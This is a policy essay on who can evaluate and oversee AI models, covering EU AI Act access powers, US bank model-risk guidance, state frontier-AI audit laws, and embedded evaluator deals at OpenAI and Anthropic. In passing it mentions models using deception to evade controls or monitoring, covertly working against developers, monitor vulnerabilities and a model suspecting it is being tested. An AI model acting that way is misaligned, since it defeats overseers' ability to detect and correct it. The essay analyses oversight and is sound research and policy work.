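Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Office can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information the provider has given isn't enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint outside experts, who must have current expertise in AI and be independent of the providers. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

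Under Article 92, the Office can request access through a programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An ordinary interface gives only black-box access. Source code adds limited information, because a language model's code mostly describes how to carry out the arithmetic, and the weights are in separate files. "Further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover weights and activations, but the article mentions neither, so a provider could dispute a request for them.

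Annex VII of the Act is more explicit. It covers notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to check whether products meet EU rules. As adopted in 2024, it allows a notified body access to a system's "training and trained models", including their "relevant parameters", which include the weights. The body must give reasons for its request, and it can ask only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

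Notified bodies can examine a system's weights only as a last resort, and this power applies to few stand-alone systems. Providers assess their own hiring, education and benefits systems, and notified bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. Leaving the weights until last makes sense for a program that screens CVs, because an auditor can test it on thousands of applications. It makes less sense for a system whose worst failure would be rare and disastrous, because ordinary tests could miss the problem and the notified body would then have no reason to ask for the weights.

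### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for those rules, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* covers the general timetable and the change to the AI literacy provision.

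| Provision | Original date | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 92, evaluations by the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | In force since then |
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |

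In December 2026, no employer in the EU yet has to give its overseers the competence and authority that Article 26 describes. Many systems will be exempt even after the new dates, because the rules generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before then unless somebody significantly changes its design. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". According to Abreu Advogados, providers and deployers must still promote adequate knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a specific level. This may change little in practice, since the old duty was only to do their best and nobody had said what level was sufficient. But with Articles 14 and 26 postponed, the weakened duty is the Act's main rule about what people who work with AI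 should know.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). So the EU has delayed its rules for front-line overseers but strengthened the regulator most likely to employ specialists.

### "Effective challenge" in American banks

US bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Banks use statistical models to set credit limits, estimate losses and value assets, and a faulty model can lose them a lot of money. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

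Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The accountants who found bugs in the Post Office's software, for example, had the competence but too little influence. Under SR 11-7, the staff who validated a model generally couldn't be its developers or users, and they couldn't have a stake in the result. If developers did some of the testing, an independent person had to review it critically.

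The validators had to examine a model's inputs, processing and outputs, even if the bank had bought the model. They assessed whether each model's design was sound, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with what happened. The bank also had to document each model in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. Of the rules discussed here, this one came closest to requiring overseers to understand a model's internals. A validator could meet it for a credit formula with 20 variables, but nobody could fully meet it for a large language model.

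The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Their new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge but loosens the guidance around it.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Who should challenge a model** | Objective, informed parties | Objective experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made |
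| **How often to review it** | At least once a year | It depends on the model and its use |
| **What to document** | Enough for an outsider to understand how the model operates | "Adequate" documentation |
| **Which banks it is for** | All those the regulators supervise, according to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| **Generative and agentic AI** | Not mentioned | Excluded |

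The new guidance also states that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that SR 11-7 was also only guidance, but banks relied on it heavily.

The 2026 guidance does cover other kinds of AI, such as a learned model that scores loan applications. It says that a bank may not be able to evaluate the theory behind every model, and suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models as more practical ways to judge whether a design is sound. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still try to understand the model's design, development data and performance. Many hospitals that installed Epic's first sepsis model did much less than this to understand it.

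The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly. As a result, a bank has detailed guidance for a collection of decision trees that predicts defaults, but only a general instruction to use suitable controls for a language model that reads loan files or moves money. SR 11-7 might not have covered these systems well either, because it defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and a chatbot mostly produces text.

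Regulators are starting to ask banks about such systems. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a plan in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. But banks have no official standard for what counts as control, or for who should be able to challenge their answers.

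### Frontier developers and their auditors

Three US states have passed laws about the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the most demanding parts of SB 315 start a year later. All three laws apply their strictest rules to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

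These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The laws largely let developers decide how to study their models, so a developer could rely on interpretability research or on outside tests alone.

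Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York require developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. A developer could therefore comply with those laws while giving outsiders a very small role.

#### What an Illinois auditor must know and may see

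From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This requirement applies to the auditing organisation, so the lead auditor who signs the report doesn't have to be such an expert. The Act doesn't specify expertise in internals.

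The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, though an auditor who wants to be hired again next year may still hesitate to write a harsh report.

The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. "Materials" suggests documents more than a running model, and the Act doesn't specify whether the auditor can examine weights or activations. Its rules on frameworks and incidents mention weights only as something to protect from theft and tampering.

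The auditor has to find out whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, and this determines what she needs to see. If the developer promises in its framework that specialists will probe a model's activations for signs of deception before release, the auditor would have to check that they did so, and would probably need someone who could tell a careful probe from a careless one. If the developer promises only to question the model, it could pass the audit without anyone examining the model's internals. A developer can therefore make its audits easier by promising less, although it would have to publish the weaker promise.

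The report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days and send it to the state. Readers should therefore often be able to tell whether the auditor examined the model or only the paperwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) puts the penalty for failing to have the audit done at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford either, so publicity may matter more than the fine.

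Latham & Watkins expects few organisations to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but nobody has yet settled them for frontier models.

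The Illinois incident rules come closer to addressing what a model is doing. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred, so a developer that can't detect deception would have nothing to report. The rule would work better if it also required developers to look for deception.

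### Do human-oversight rules give false reassurance?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks many rules of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The policies then make faulty or controversial systems seem acceptable, because an official can answer any objection by pointing to the human in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

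Eric Loomis objected when a Wisconsin judge considered his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because the company that made it kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as they received written warnings about the program's limits and didn't treat the scores as decisive. The court trusted judges to weigh the scores properly, but neither the warnings nor their discretion let them tell whether a particular defendant's score was wrong.

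Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it. He calls this a move from human oversight to institutional oversight.

One reply is that people sometimes do catch a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also compare the score with what the caller had told them. The study shows that human review isn't always useless, but Green's criticism still applies to reviewers who see little except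 the system's own output.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it doesn't rely on human oversight alone. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 particularly targets risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". However, those may be the risks that a human overseer is least able to notice, since the developer's tests failed to remove them.

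Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence but want to improve oversight instead of giving up on it. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible, with measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and review of the overseers themselves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, lists what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A law can't give overseers access to facts that nobody has, though it can fairly easily grant them the power to change the outcome.

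These replies are compatible with Green's best proposal, which is to demand evidence that a human check works before relying on it. If an agency had to show that its caseworkers catch most of the serious errors planted in their files, it would have a reason to give them enough time and information. If the caseworkers still missed too many of the errors, the agency would have to find another safeguard or stop using the system.

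None of the rules in force or due to take effect clearly imposes that test. They differ mainly in whose knowledge they rely on:

| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | Does it reach the internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Front-line overseers | Capacities, limitations, automation bias and how to interpret the output | No, except through any interpretation tools |
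| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who work with AI | AI in general, to no set level | No |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office and its experts | Whether a general-purpose model complies or poses a systemic risk | Possibly |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified bodies | Whether a high-risk system meets the requirements | Yes, as a last resort |
| US banking guidance, 2026 | Independent experts working for the bank | Design, assumptions, data and performance | Partly, but it excludes generative and agentic AI |
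| California and New York | The developer | The catastrophic risks of its models | Only if the developer chooses |
| Illinois | The developer and an outside auditor | The same risks, and whether the developer followed the law and its own framework | Not expressly |

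## Who are the specialists, and can the public rely on them?

Most people will have to take somebody else's word about whether a model is sound. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be rational. Suppose a doctor has good evidence that a drug is safe, and her patient has good reason to think she has such evidence. Then the patient has good reason to believe the drug is safe, even though he hasn't seen the evidence and couldn't evaluate it. If he insisted on judging everything for himself, he would often end up with worse beliefs.

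Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, because no one person could have done all the work. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that the safety of such reliance depends on the expert's character. She has to be truthful and careful as well as skilled, and to recognise the limits of her knowledge.

An outsider still needs a way to tell which experts are reliable. Alvin Goldman, whose theory of reliable belief Durán and Formanek adapted to simulations, addressed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. The novice can consider their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with each of them.

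### Goldman's tests applied to AI

A novice can't judge most of the specialists' arguments directly. If one specialist reports that a probe detected no deception and another replies that the probe is unreliable, she can at most notice which one answers objections. Goldman thought this could be some evidence of expertise, but a good debater can be wrong. In AI the premises may also be secret, so even a well-informed reader may be unable to check them.

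Agreement among experts, like agreement between AI checkers, counts for less when their opinions aren't independent. Suppose a novice thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each specialist endorses 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

P(endorses it, if safe) / P(endorses it, if unsafe).

The first endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, which makes the model 80% likely to be safe. A second, independent endorsement raises this to 94%. If the second specialist always repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 80%. If she copies it half the time and otherwise judges for herself, the probability rises to 86%.

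AI safety is a small field. The evaluator METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this admission in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Such ties make agreement between METR and a developer less informative than agreement between strangers, though they don't show that METR's staff copy anyone's opinions.

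The public can learn little from specialists' credentials, because no profession licenses people to examine language models. A specialist's strongest credential is often a job at a leading developer, which demonstrates skill but may also create a conflict of interest.

Evaluators' interests are sometimes easy to find out. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that this nonprofit research laboratory received 32% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing directly from either company. Donors who can't dictate findings may still stop giving, so the interest remains, but the disclosure lets readers take it into account.

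Track records are potentially the most useful evidence for a novice. Goldman pointed out that anyone can see whether an eclipse happens, even though only an astronomer can predict it. Some AI findings can be checked in a similar way. When METR tested part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents in March 2026, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which engineers can confirm by reproducing them. A verdict that catastrophic risk is low is much harder to check, because if no catastrophe follows, the evaluator may have been right or the risk may have been considerable and everyone was lucky.

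### Who can examine a leading model?

Many academics study the internals of models with published weights, but white-box access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models is mostly limited to the companies' own employees. Any count of the specialists who can study those models would be a guess, because it depends on how many employees can open the weights and how many of those know how to interpret them.

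The outside teams are small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks on the March assessment. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. By October, six METR employees were working at Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). These figures overstate the number of outsiders who can read activations, because access to a company's records, staff and monitoring tools needn't include access to a model's internals.

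Charnock and colleagues call such arrangements *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models through an ordinary interface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is sound, because testing a model just before release cannot prevent an accident during its development.

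### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Some details of their work come from OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and others come from the assessors themselves.

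| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to help monitor and debug them and improve the model's alignment | The models' internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
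| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures its monitors missed | Samples from versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their full written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

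Only Goodfire has the explicit task of analysing internals. The other three can learn a lot about how a model was trained and how it behaves, which also takes specialist knowledge, but they seem to rely mainly on records and tests.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is more open about the limits of its own project, which lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The two organisations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

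#### The terms

OpenAI decides how much the assessors see. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution for a company with valuable secrets, but it also lets OpenAI reject the people who would assess it.

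Both Apollo and Transluce must let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't use this right merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

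A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before a model's release, and Transluce has to leave its findings about that stage out of what it publishes. It can include them in its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee and to OpenAI's executives. The findings can therefore reach people who aren't executives, but only within OpenAI's own structure.

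In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this time, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay makes less sense when assessors find that a model deceives its overseers, because users might want to know that before it is fixed.

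NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) presents the main objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team without OpenAI's advance approval, so that employee can't discuss a safety concern with Apollo in confidence.

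OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, fairly concludes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, that its partners are credible, and that the company still hasn't given them what Altman promised.

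#### Goodfire's several interests

Goodfire, which sells its tools to developers, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public gets little from an assessment written mainly for the company being assessed.

Goodfire also has ties to two rival developers. Anthropic invested in it in 2025. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to explain why its AI had caused security breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* covers the talks. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good on its own. That counts in its favour, but Goodfire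 could still sell itself to OpenAI for billions one day, which gives it a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

Of the assessors, only Goodfire has the task of examining the internals of OpenAI's models, and it also has the clearest commercial interest in the result. This suggests that the skill is scarce and that developers and their suppliers have much of it, though it doesn't show that Goodfire's researchers are biased.

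### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can say when it disagrees with its host. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

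The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. The remaining evidence is weaker. METR's estimate from benchmark scores is 1.9, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

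Readers therefore have to do what Hardwig described and believe METR because they think it has good evidence. METR said that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. To earn that reliance, it listed the kinds of evidence Anthropic had redacted and reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check could have helped outsiders judge whether this split matched the company's promises.

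METR has also criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access afterwards. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

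This is a fairly good record, but it doesn't settle whether METR is independent. METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Its main finding also isn't clearly unwelcome to Anthropic, because rapid progress may attract investors as well as alarm regulators, and METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which is a stronger sign of its honesty.

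#### A job offer during the assessment

One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses the case to criticise AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. On its checklist, evaluators state whether they *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR could truthfully answer no, and so could someone who had left the developer a month earlier. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous four years. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding in them but doesn't forbid a competitor from controlling them.

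METR's disclosure went further than the checklist, so a better checklist would mostly affect less scrupulous evaluators. It would be easy to ask evaluators about recent jobs with developers and pending offers, but harder to exclude everyone who has them, because many of the people able to do this work have worked for a developer or might soon. Having an unconflicted colleague review the work, as METR did, is a sensible compromise while the field remains small.

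### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

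The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A developer must be able to protect its secrets, and some of what safety staff know would help competitors or attackers. But Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, so OpenAI lost people with the skills that oversight needs. Other employees may also have become more cautious, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

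Employees on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, announced five weeks later, know that they may talk to an assessor, which protects them better than an unwritten understanding would. But the list also gives other employees a clear reason to keep quiet. An assessor could learn more if OpenAI also let any employee report a safety concern in confidence, with rules about which technical details to leave out.

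### Amodei's proposal to make evaluators compulsory

Everything described so far depends on the developers' consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require the leading laboratories to have evaluators working inside them. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

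Amodei had proposed a voluntary version in September, comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges attacked the comparison at the time, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The lack of independent authority is the most important difference from banking, because a bank can't send away an examiner whose report it dislikes. A law of the kind Amodei proposed in November could remove that difference, but it wouldn't by itself produce more evaluators or loosen their ties to the companies. The FAA's experience with Boeing shows that legal power achieves little when a regulator has too few engineers to use it.

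David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies favour rules which they can shape and smaller rivals can't afford. It would have some merit if the law let developers choose their own evaluators and set the terms. It would have less if a public body did both, because a company seeking favourable rules would be unlikely to ask for strict inspection by people it can't choose.

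Critics who want stronger rules have a different reason for suspicion. In October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin attacked a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his objection that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended the company's record, including its support for California's SB 53. The November proposal does include a power to block training, but how useful that power is will depend on the standard of proof in the bill's text.

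### What would make reliance reasonable

Specialists need skill and, as Hardwig asked, modesty about its limits. Some evaluators already show this modesty. Apollo Research found much less misbehaviour in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier models, but reported less confidence in this finding because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. The other requirements mostly concern the evaluator's position.

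An evaluator needs access that the developer can't withdraw in response to criticism. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing, and that assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. They would let developers redact only narrowly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a fair case for some secrecy, since certain details could help malicious actors or competitors. But somebody who doesn't answer to the developer should still read the evidence withheld from the public. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report.

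More than one team should also examine the same claim. OpenAI's four assessors study different questions, so the public can't learn much from whether they agree. If two teams with different funders and methods separately investigated whether OpenAI's models try to undermine its safeguards, their agreement would be more convincing than either report alone, and if they disagreed, outsiders would know where to press for evidence.

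These arrangements would come close to the institution that Knowles and Richards think the public should rely on instead of its own judgement. They would need many more specialists than the few outsiders now at work. Developers, which can afford to hire the best specialists, are a poor choice to pay the others directly. Banks in the United States pay fees to the federal agency that examines them, but the agency hires the examiners and decides what they look at. Legislators could fund AI evaluators in the same way.
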